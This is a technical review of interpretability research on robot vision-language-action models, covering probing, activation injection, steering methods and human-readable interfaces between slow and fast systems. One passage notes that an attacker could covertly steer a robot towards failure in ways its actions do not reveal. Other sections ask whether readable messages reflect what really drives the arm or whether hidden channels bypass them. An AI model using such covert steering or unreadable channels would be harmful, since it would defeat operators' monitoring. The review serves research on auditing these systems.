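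None of these studies trained a probe on a single compressed latent like the one in Helix. OpenHelix would be a good place to start because it is open and its simulator records the position of every block. A researcher could train a probe to predict a block's position from the 512 numbers the controller receives, and compare versions of the model with and without the auxiliary task. If the probe's predictions tracked the block as it moved, the constant scores for "left" and "right" would be due to a limitation of the word list. If they did not, even with the auxiliary task, the case that the latent carries little more than the instruction would be much stronger.

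## Changing the latent to test and steer the robot

A probe can show that a latent identifies the cup, but not that the robot uses this information. To test whether it does, a researcher can change the latent and keep everything else, including the camera image, the same. If the arm then goes to the kettle instead, the change in the latent caused the switch, so intervention gives stronger evidence than probing about what the robot uses.

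Interventions can also mislead, because an altered hidden state may be unlike any that the network produces by itself, and the robot may fail for that reason alone. A good experiment therefore includes random changes of the same size. If these only disrupt the robot, while the meaningful change sends it to a different target, then the effect depends on the content of the change and not just its size.

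### Activation injection

Grant and colleagues intervened on whole episodes with activation injection:

1. The robot completes task A, and the software saves the hidden states of chosen layers at every step.
2. The robot starts task B, with B's instruction and B's scene.
3. At each step *t*, the software overwrites the same layers with the states from step *t* of task A: Hₜᴮ ← Hₜᴬ.
4. Any later layers run as usual, and the researchers check which task the arm's movement resembles.

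In π0.5, they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, for all 50 action tokens. They measured the resemblance with

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

Here *a* is the action after injection, and *a_A* and *a_B* are the actions from normal runs of the two tasks. The cosine is 1 when two actions point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated, so a positive Δ means the movement is closer to task A. Two tasks often require similar movements, such as lowering the gripper, and Δ is then close to zero. The override rate excludes these ties, where Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and is the share of the remaining cases in which Δ is above 0.05.

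| Model | Episodes | Task B completed | Override rate without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (by velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Leaving out ties hardly matters for π0.5, where they make up 0.3% of steps. In X-VLA they make up 60.0%, so its 99.8% covers only the other 40% of steps. GR00T N1.5's 6.7% comes from 180 episodes and a different measure, which compares the direction of the gripper's velocity. By that measure, the arm usually moved more like task B, although it never completed that task.

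Injecting random vectors of the same size into π0.5 gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes. An injection without meaningful content would therefore probably give a rate of about half, and the rates for GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA are not far above that.

The rate can be high even if the arm doesn't retrace task A's path. In one test on π0.5, the rate was 100% with the saved steps in order and 87.0% with the steps shuffled. Grant and colleagues also compared the shapes of whole paths, which were closer to task A in 87.0% of 338 episodes, but in only 45.8% of the 24 episodes from LIBERO's Long suite.

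### The same test on a real arm

They repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a π0.5 model they had fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. The test used two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

When the software injected the stacking states while the instruction asked for the toy, the robot stacked the blocks in all 26 runs. When it injected the toy states while the instruction asked for stacking, the robot put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The robot never performed the other task instead of the instructed one in 49 runs without injection, and it did so once in 48 runs with random vectors.

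The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs with injection, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there. Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert contains a motor program tied to workspace coordinates.

The experiment can't support that conclusion by itself, because injecting at the last two layers comes close to playing back recorded motor commands. Almost nothing happens after the last layer except the conversion of its output to the directions that flow matching adds to the starting noise. If the directions all come from task A, the result is

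action = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A)

where *ε_A* and *ε_B* are the starting noise in the two runs. The researchers give this formula themselves. On the real arm they reused task A's noise, which removes the second term, and in a check in simulation the output then matched the recorded action exactly. A recording of motor commands returns to the old position whatever the model has learned about objects.

Without injection, the same model reached for the object in its new place. *LIBERO-PRO* and *Seeing Is Not Reaching* provide better evidence that VLAs remember positions, since uninjected models failed in their tests when objects moved. Injecting at an earlier layer of the expert would be more informative, because later layers could still attend to the new image and correct the movement.

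### Where the goal and the coordinates are

Grant and colleagues infer that the VLM selects the goal and the action expert holds the coordinates for reaching it. In SmolVLA, injection through the expert had an override rate of 78.6% and sent the arm to wrong places, while injection through the VLM had a rate of 25.6% and mostly made the arm stall until time ran out. The overall override rate of 52.1% is the average of the two.

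The low figure for the VLM fits poorly with the inference. If the VLM selects the goal, giving it task A's states should make the robot attempt task A rather than stall. However, as in most of their SmolVLA experiments, the researchers replaced only what the feed-forward part of each layer adds. The rest of task B's state stayed in place, which may explain both the stalling and the lower rate through the expert.

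GR00T N1.5's results also fit the inference poorly. Its 57.0% is the average of 85.6% on the Goal suite, 52.2% on Object and 33.3% on Long. If its expert held coordinates as firmly as π0.5's seems to, the robot should have followed the injected path on all three. The simulated runs used fresh noise, which adds an error to every action, but π0.5 still reached 99.6% in simulation with the same problem.

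A separate experiment gives much better evidence about goals. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, in scenes that mostly allowed several tasks. They then edited the VLM's hidden states at the positions of the missing instruction, either by inserting the average states from runs with the true instruction or by adding the difference between the states for the true instruction and for the filler. The table gives the best result from either kind of edit, measured by how often the robot completed the chosen task.

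| | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler with the edit | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Filler with a random edit | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler with another task's edit | 2 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |

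The edit restored the goal in four of the five models. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, has no separate VLM. The GR00T N1.5 result is the most relevant to dual-system designs. Editing the sixth layer of its VLM changed the 12th-layer output that the fast system receives, and that change alone was enough to make the robot choose the right task.

The experiment was limited because its edits came from runs of the same task in the same scene, so they restored a goal the robot could already carry out. They also stood in for a missing instruction and did not have to override a different one. The evidence that the VLM's states can select a goal is therefore strong in simulation, but the claim that the expert holds coordinates still rests mainly on something close to replaying a recorded run.

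### Steering speed and height through neurons

Steering uses the same kind of intervention to get behaviour that someone wants. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon and colleagues work with the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The weights *fᵢ* depend on the input *x*, but the vectors *wᵢ* do not. The researchers can match each vector to its nearest words, as in the decoding experiments. To make a robot move slowly, they pick vectors whose nearest words include "slow" and set their weights to a fixed number, such as 10, at every step.

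The first steering experiments used OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. Changing "up" vectors had far more effect in the second half of the network than in the first.

The hardware tests used π0-FAST on a UR5 arm, with six vectors for each concept and ten runs per version. The training recordings showed the robot carrying a toy at different heights or speeds, but the instructions never mentioned the difference. Steering with "low" vectors gave the lowest paths, and "slow" vectors gave the smallest movements. "High" and "fast" vectors changed little. Adding the words to the prompt had less effect than steering.

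In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions, while the software computed what each steered version would have done at the same moment. The result for "slow" therefore describes predicted commands rather than the robot's actual movement. Häon and colleagues also warn that a vector's meaning can change between models or tasks, so a vector for "up" in one may have a different effect in another.

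### Steering towards a grasp or an object

Buurmeijer and colleagues don't rely on words to find the right direction. They train a linear probe, which they call an observer, to predict a property *ξ* from the VLM's hidden states, averaged over tokens:

ξ̂ = Wᵀx + b

The property could be the height of a movement, or whether the robot will take the mug by its handle. An engineer sets a permitted range for it. When the prediction falls below the minimum, the controller adds

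u = (ξ_min − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖²

to the hidden state of every token. Substituting x + u into the observer gives exactly ξ_min, and no smaller change would do so. A matching formula applies above the maximum, and inside the range the controller does nothing. A fixed push would instead move every state by the same amount, including those that needed no correction.

The changes reach the robot through the message between the two networks, because π0.5's action expert attends to the VLM's layers. They add about 1% to the computing time. On a real arm with the standard DROID set-up, each method had 50 runs per task:

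| Desired behaviour | π0.5 | Changed prompt | Neuron steering | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a full coffee mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Every method grasped an object in every run, so the steering changed what the robot did without making it worse at grasping. The blender and oven tests ended once the robot had chosen an object, so it did not have to finish the task. The researchers also fitted each observer to the 50 unsteered runs of the same task, so the results don't show how the observer would work in a new kitchen.

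In simulation, the method also kept the robot's lift below 10 centimetres or above 20 far more often than changing the prompt did. Limiting the motor commands directly worked well too, as expected for a height limit. Steering is more useful for a requirement such as "not the fork", which no simple limit on movement can express.

### Blending two tasks

According to Grant and colleagues, Quanyi Li (2026) steered π0 by mixing the text of two tasks inside the network. Li averaged the hidden states of the text tokens for each task and interpolated between the averages:

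h = (1 − λ) h_A + λ h_B

With *λ* between 0 and 1, the robot chained the two behaviours into a task it had not learned as a whole. Li also found that π0 links an object's name to the object's position in the demonstrations, so a blended task would probably fail if somebody had moved the objects.

Swann and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features to steer which object π0.5 chose on a real DROID arm. They left the prompt empty, so no instruction competed with the steering, as was also the case with the edits that restored a missing goal.

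### Steering towards success

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to improve a robot's performance on the task it already has. They steer the action expert, which changes how the fast system uses the latent without changing the latent itself.

The method starts with 15 runs of a task, some successful and some not. For each group, the software collects the hidden states of one layer and computes their covariance matrix *R*, which describes how much they vary in each direction. It then builds a filter called a conceptor:

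C = R (R + α⁻² I)⁻¹

*I* is the identity matrix. A direction with variance *λ* keeps the fraction λ / (λ + α⁻²) of its strength, so the filter passes directions that vary a lot and weakens the rest. The setting *α* decides how strict it is. A further formula combines the two filters into *C_steer*, which keeps directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures. While the robot runs, each hidden state *h* becomes

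h′ = (1 − β) h + β C_steer h

Most of the best results used a *β* of 0.1 or 0.3, so the filter changes only part of the state.

| Model and simulated test | Normal success | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO Long | 43% | 80% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO Long | 62% | 84% |
| GR00T N1.5, seven RoboCasa tasks | 59% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, seven RoboCasa tasks | 32% | 46% |

π0.5 normally does much better than 43% on LIBERO. Miao and colleagues used early checkpoints there because fully trained models fail too rarely to provide examples of failure. Some of the gain may therefore be what further training would have brought anyway.

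Chance may also have inflated the gains. In one appendix table, the GR00T N1.5 scores are results from 30 new runs, but in another, the same scores are the best from a sweep of settings with 15 runs each. If the second table is right and the runs were independent, the best of nine equally good settings would score on average almost 20 points above their true success rate. But filters with random directions, chosen from a sweep in the same way, scored 58%, so luck in choosing settings probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

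On a real DROID arm, π0.5's average success rate across three tasks, with 15 trials each, rose by about 40 percentage points. In one of the tasks, closing a microwave, a filter built from a single successful run raised the success rate to 46%.

### What an operator can do with steering today

With the model's weights and a few dozen labelled runs, an operator can correct a robot's habit, such as dipping a finger in the coffee, without retraining the model. The correction takes almost no time, and the operator can switch it off. Injection experiments may also help diagnose faults. Grant and colleagues suggest that the fault is probably in the action expert if the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, and probably in the VLM if it never commits to a movement. This rule comes largely from the SmolVLA results, so it is only a first guess.

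None of these methods is reliable enough to prevent harm. The controller guarantees that the observer's prediction falls in the permitted range, but the robot may still do something else, and in 26% of the mug runs it took the mug by the rim. Even 50 safe choices out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee safety.

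Side effects are another problem. When Grant and colleagues blended only 25% of another task's states into π0.5's expert, the robot switched tasks in just 4 of 35 episodes, but its successes at the requested task fell from 34 to 19. Steering can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In a simulated test where the robot was supposed to grasp a wine bottle by its base, it did so in 28% of normal runs but only 3% of runs with neuron steering.

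Which intervention works also depends on the architecture. In π0.5, adding a single direction to all the instruction's tokens restored the goal in 113 of 150 episodes, but the same kind of edit worked in none of 150 episodes in SmolVLA. Strongly suppressing sparse-autoencoder features cut the success rate by 84 percentage points in π0.5's expert and by 6 in OpenVLA-OFT. An engineer who replaces the VLM or retrains the controller would have to find and test the steering directions again.

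The evidence from altering hidden states on real robots is also limited to models from the π0 family, each controlling a single arm. In these studies, the researchers steered GR00T N1.5 only in simulation, and they did not steer any model that passes one compressed vector, as Helix did.

An attacker can also use steering. Miao and colleagues point out that the same calculation could direct a robot towards failure, and that a steered model is hard to tell from a normal one by its actions alone. They recommend that operators log every filter they apply and monitor the robot's actions separately.

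## Interfaces built to be both learned and readable

Probing and steering recover some of a latent's meaning after training. Several research groups instead build readability into training, hoping to keep the benefits of a learned message without people having to decode it afterwards.

In any such design, it matters whether the fast system also receives something people can't read, as the action experts in the π models do. Even a fully readable message may have little effect if the fast system also gets the instruction and camera images directly.

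### Latents with a decoder for text

Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, train a VLM to reason in six latent vectors instead of about 250 text tokens. A teacher VLM first writes five reasoning texts for each example, and a reward scores them, partly by how well the planned path matches a recorded one. A student VLM of the same size then produces six vectors, and a small language model called the verbaliser turns them into words. With *z* for the six vectors, *τ⁺* for the teacher's best text and *τ⁻* for its worst, training minimises

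L_verb = −E log σ( β [ log( p(τ⁺ | z) / p_ref(τ⁺) ) − log( p(τ⁻ | z) / p_ref(τ⁻) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability the verbaliser assigns to a text when it receives the latents, and *p_ref* is the probability without them. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is 0.1. The loss falls when the latents make the better text more likely relative to the worse one. The verbaliser learns to write the better text for the first 3,000 steps. It is then frozen, and only the student learns for the last 1,500 steps.

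The student takes 0.8 seconds per decision, while ThinkAct-3B, an earlier model of the same size that reasons in text, takes 5.7 seconds. The student succeeds only slightly more often than its text-writing teacher, averaging 68.2% across three simulated benchmarks compared with the teacher's 67.2%.

### What the arm receives in Fast-ThinkAct

In Fast-ThinkAct, the student processes five spatial tokens after the six latents. A small network converts the final hidden state of each spatial token into a point in the camera image, and together the points trace the gripper's planned path. The action model attends to the keys and values of these spatial tokens from the VLM's earlier layers. It receives neither the text nor the six latents, but Huang and colleagues also list the image and the instruction among its inputs.

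Suppose the user asks for the cup and the verbaliser prints that the arm will reach for the cup. The spatial tokens can draw on the six latents, but they can also attend directly to the image and the instruction, so the arm could go to the cup even if the latents contained no information about it.

To test whether the latents guide the arm, a researcher could replace the six latents with those from a run in which the user asked for the kettle, and change nothing else. The text should then mention the kettle. If the plotted points and the arm still go to the cup, the text does not reflect what guides the movement. If both go to the kettle, the latents guide the movement. If only the points shift to the kettle, the action model is relying on its other inputs.

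Huang and colleagues publish sample texts but no test of this kind. In one of their ablations, training without L_verb lowered success on LIBERO only from 89.7% to 88.6%, but it lowered the average score on three sets of questions about everyday and robot scenes from 52.8 to 48.5. The training that makes the latents readable seems to matter more for answering questions than for moving the arm. The latents might still guide the arm in a form that the verbaliser can't decode.

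The plotted points are a better guide to the message than the text is, because they come from the same tokens as the message. However, they come from the last layer, while the action model uses hidden states from earlier layers. Passing on the final hidden states instead brought the message closer to what people can see, but lowered success on LIBERO by 2.6 percentage points, to 87.1%.

A decoder trained together with the latents can also write fluent sentences that the latents don't support, since a language model fills gaps with whatever usually happens. Because of the division by *p_ref*, the verbaliser gets no credit in training for text it would have written anyway, but nothing removes such text from the output. Giving it latents from an unrelated scene would show which phrases it writes regardless. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser sometimes produces "plausible but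 inaccurate descriptions" and note that these can't affect the robot, because the verbaliser plays no part in control. The robot's success rate therefore can't reveal them. The published samples come from question answering, such as whether a room is on the ground floor, rather than from a robot performing tasks.

### Codebooks of movement

Another approach trains the VLM to choose from a codebook, a finite list of learned vectors. When the codebook is learned from video, an encoder compares an image with a later one and replaces its output with the nearest codebook entries. A decoder is trained to rebuild the later image from the earlier image and the chosen entries, so the entries come to represent what changed. This requires no robot commands, so the training can use videos of people. A codebook can also represent chunks of robot actions in a similar way.

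Nobody assigns meanings to the entries in advance. But because the list is finite, a person could label each entry once by watching the clips that share it. This is impractical for continuous vectors, which may never repeat.

Models use these codes differently. *From Pixels to Tokens* describes UniVLA as predicting codes that a separate decoder turns into robot actions, and Moto as generating codes and actions within one network. To compare such methods fairly, the study trained versions of a single 2-billion-parameter VLM with the same action network:

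| What the VLM learns besides the action | LIBERO | LIBERO Long | RoboTwin, four tasks | Real arm, familiar scenes | Real arm, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.1% | 85.8% | 60.5% | 77% | 17% |
| To match vectors for image change | 97.0% | 94.8% | 70.5% | 80% | 57% |
| To predict codes for image change | 97.1% | 96.6% | 71.8% | 83% | 67% |
| To predict those codes, with separate action tokens that draw on them | 96.6% | 94.2% | 73.8% | 77% | 70% |
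| To predict codes for actions | 95.5% | 92.6% | 78.0% | 83% | 50% |

Codes for image change helped most with long tasks and changed scenes, while codes for actions helped most on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. The real-arm tests included ten attempts with each of three objects. These were enough to show that the extra training helped in changed scenes, but too few to rank the methods.

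The study also replaced the codes with the continuous vectors the encoder had chosen them from. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 94.4% for image change and from 95.5% to 93.3% for actions. Continuous vectors can hold more information than codes, but the extra capacity did not help here. Codes may be easier for a VLM to predict because it already learns to choose from a vocabulary.

However, the codes in this study are only a training target. The action network receives hidden states from the second half of the VLM's layers, along with the image tokens and the robot's joint readings, but not the chosen codes. A display could list the codes, but the hidden states may contain much more information.

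### A path decoded from CAC-VLA

*CAC-VLA* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds eight query tokens to π0.5 and trains them to match an encoding of the next ten recorded actions. The first few vectors in the encoding describe the rough movement, and the rest add detail. The VLM predicts continuous vectors rather than codebook entries. An engineer can pass its predictions through the matching decoder and plot the resulting path.

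The action expert can't attend to the query tokens themselves, only to the predicted vectors. At each layer, it combines them with its own hidden state *x*:

x′ = x + g · u

Here *u* is the information it retrieves from the predicted vectors by cross-attention, and *g* is a learned gate with values between 0 and 1.

The model outperforms π0.5 in all three comparisons. On LIBERO-Plus, it succeeds in 90.4% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for π0.5 after training on the same benchmark. On a version of CALVIN that uses the same desk for training and testing, it completes an average of 3.94 tasks per chain, compared with 3.64 for π0.5. On a real arm, it placed a block in a basket in 16 of 25 attempts, and π0.5 did so in 4.

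But besides the readable path, the action expert also attends to the VLM's ordinary image and text tokens, which are not read out. When Xiong and colleagues kept the prediction task but stopped passing the predicted vectors to the action expert, success on LIBERO-Plus was still 87.95%, so passing them adds about 2.5 percentage points. With about 10,000 test tasks, chance in the testing can't explain that difference, but variation between training runs might.

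The predicted vectors also had the strongest effect while the arm moved freely and a weaker one during contact with objects, so the decoded path would be the least reliable guide for an observer when the gripper closes. Xiong and colleagues' published examples compare decoded paths with recorded ones, which shows that the VLM can predict movement but not that the arm follows the prediction.

### Coarse actions as the whole message

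Libra-VLA passes the coarse movements themselves. Each component of an action lies between −1 and 1, and Wei and colleagues divide that range into *N* equal bins:

bin = ⌊ N (a + 1) / 2 ⌋

Libra-VLA rounds each action component into one of ten bins, so 0.34 falls in bin 6, which covers 0.2 to 0.4. The VLM learns to predict the bins of the recorded actions, so the rounding rule fixes their meaning and training can't change it. The fast system receives only these bins and features from its own image encoder. Libra-VLA averages 97.2% on LIBERO, even though the bins for ten steps of seven components hold only 70 × log₂ 10 ≈ 230 bits, about 1/35 of the capacity of a 512-number latent.

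Changing the number of bins shows how much the message matters. Wei and colleagues also tested a version whose fast system has no image encoder and presumably gets its visual information from the VLM's features:

| Bins | Own encoder, Goal suite | Own encoder, all suites | No encoder, Goal suite | No encoder, all suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.6% | 79.0% | 95.4% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 97.2% | 96.0% | 95.1% |
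| 50 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 78.2% | 87.5% |
| 100 | 92.8% | 93.9% | 70.8% | 83.9% |

With two bins, the message gives only the sign of each component. The fast system in the full model then often can't identify the requested Goal task, and success falls to 38.6%. The version without an encoder still succeeds 95.4% of the time, probably because the VLM's features also contain the instruction. This difference is good evidence that no hidden channel carries the instruction in the full model. Using more than ten bins lowered success, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the VLM making more mistakes when it has to be more precise.

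The fast system also has to learn to handle such mistakes. It trains on the true bins until the VLM predicts well enough, and then on the VLM's predictions. Training only on true bins gave 96.0%, and only on predictions gave 95.5%.

It is less clear whether Libra-VLA outperforms models with unreadable messages. Libra-VLA scored 82.3% on LIBERO-Plus after training on that benchmark, while Wei and colleagues measured 75.7% for π0.5. But they trained only π0.5's image encoder and action expert, and Xiong and colleagues report 87.5% for the same model.

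The system in *Fast and Accurate*, called EMS, passes even less. Its slow system is π0, and its fast system learns by imitating π0's successful runs. Both receive the same images and instruction, and when control changes hands, the robot carries out the average of one action from each:

a = (a_fast + a_slow) / 2

On LIBERO, EMS succeeded in 92.4% of attempts, compared with 94.15% for π0 alone and 86.95% for the fast system alone. It sent 93 actions a second, compared with 50 for π0. In a bowl-stacking test with two real arms, EMS succeeded in seven of ten runs and π0 in all ten. EMS was faster, averaging 23 seconds to π0's 29. The systems pass no plan between them, so there is no hidden message. Each works out the task inside its own network, where people can't read it.

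### Written reasoning with a point in the image

*ABot-N1* (Gong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines text with positions that anyone can plot. The model guides a four-legged robot through buildings and streets. Its slow system, a VLM with 4 billion parameters, marks a spot on the ground a few metres ahead where the robot can safely walk, and marks the goal once it is visible. For two of the five types of task, it also writes out its reasoning.

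The fast system is another VLM, with 2 billion parameters. It receives the text, the marked points, the images they refer to, the current camera views and the original instruction, and predicts the robot's next five positions. The two systems train separately. For one type of task, the slow system also learns from rewards for marking points near the right place and away from obstacles and traffic lanes.

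Gong and colleagues can use plain regression instead of flow matching because the marked point already determines which way the robot goes around an obstacle.

On outdoor routes to a given position, the model succeeded in 92.9% of attempts, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, ABot-N0. The new model reached the entrance of a named shop in 77.3% of attempts, compared with 42.3% for the best earlier model. But its collision rate when following a person among distracting pedestrians was 17.9%, up from 11.6%. Gong and colleagues report no results for the model without the text or without the points, so it is unclear how much either contributes. They attribute the outdoor gains to reasoning-guided points, even though the slow system writes no reasoning for that type of task.

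Everything the slow system passes to the fast one is readable, but the fast system can also interpret the instruction and the scene itself. When training it to search for objects, Gong and colleagues randomly withheld the text and each point so that it would keep working if one was missing. The robot may therefore walk sensibly while ignoring the slow system's readable plan.

The text and the point can also conflict. For object search, the researchers kept only training texts whose described movements matched a planned route. This filter checks the training examples but not the text the model writes in operation. A researcher could test which one the robot follows at a fork by leaving "take the left path" in the text and moving the point to the right-hand path.

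None of these papers reports editing the readable part during a run and measuring whether the robot follows the edit. Wei and colleagues come closest with their two-bin test, but they trained a new model for it. A researcher could easily make such edits in Libra-VLA and ABot-N1 by writing in a different movement or moving a point by hand.
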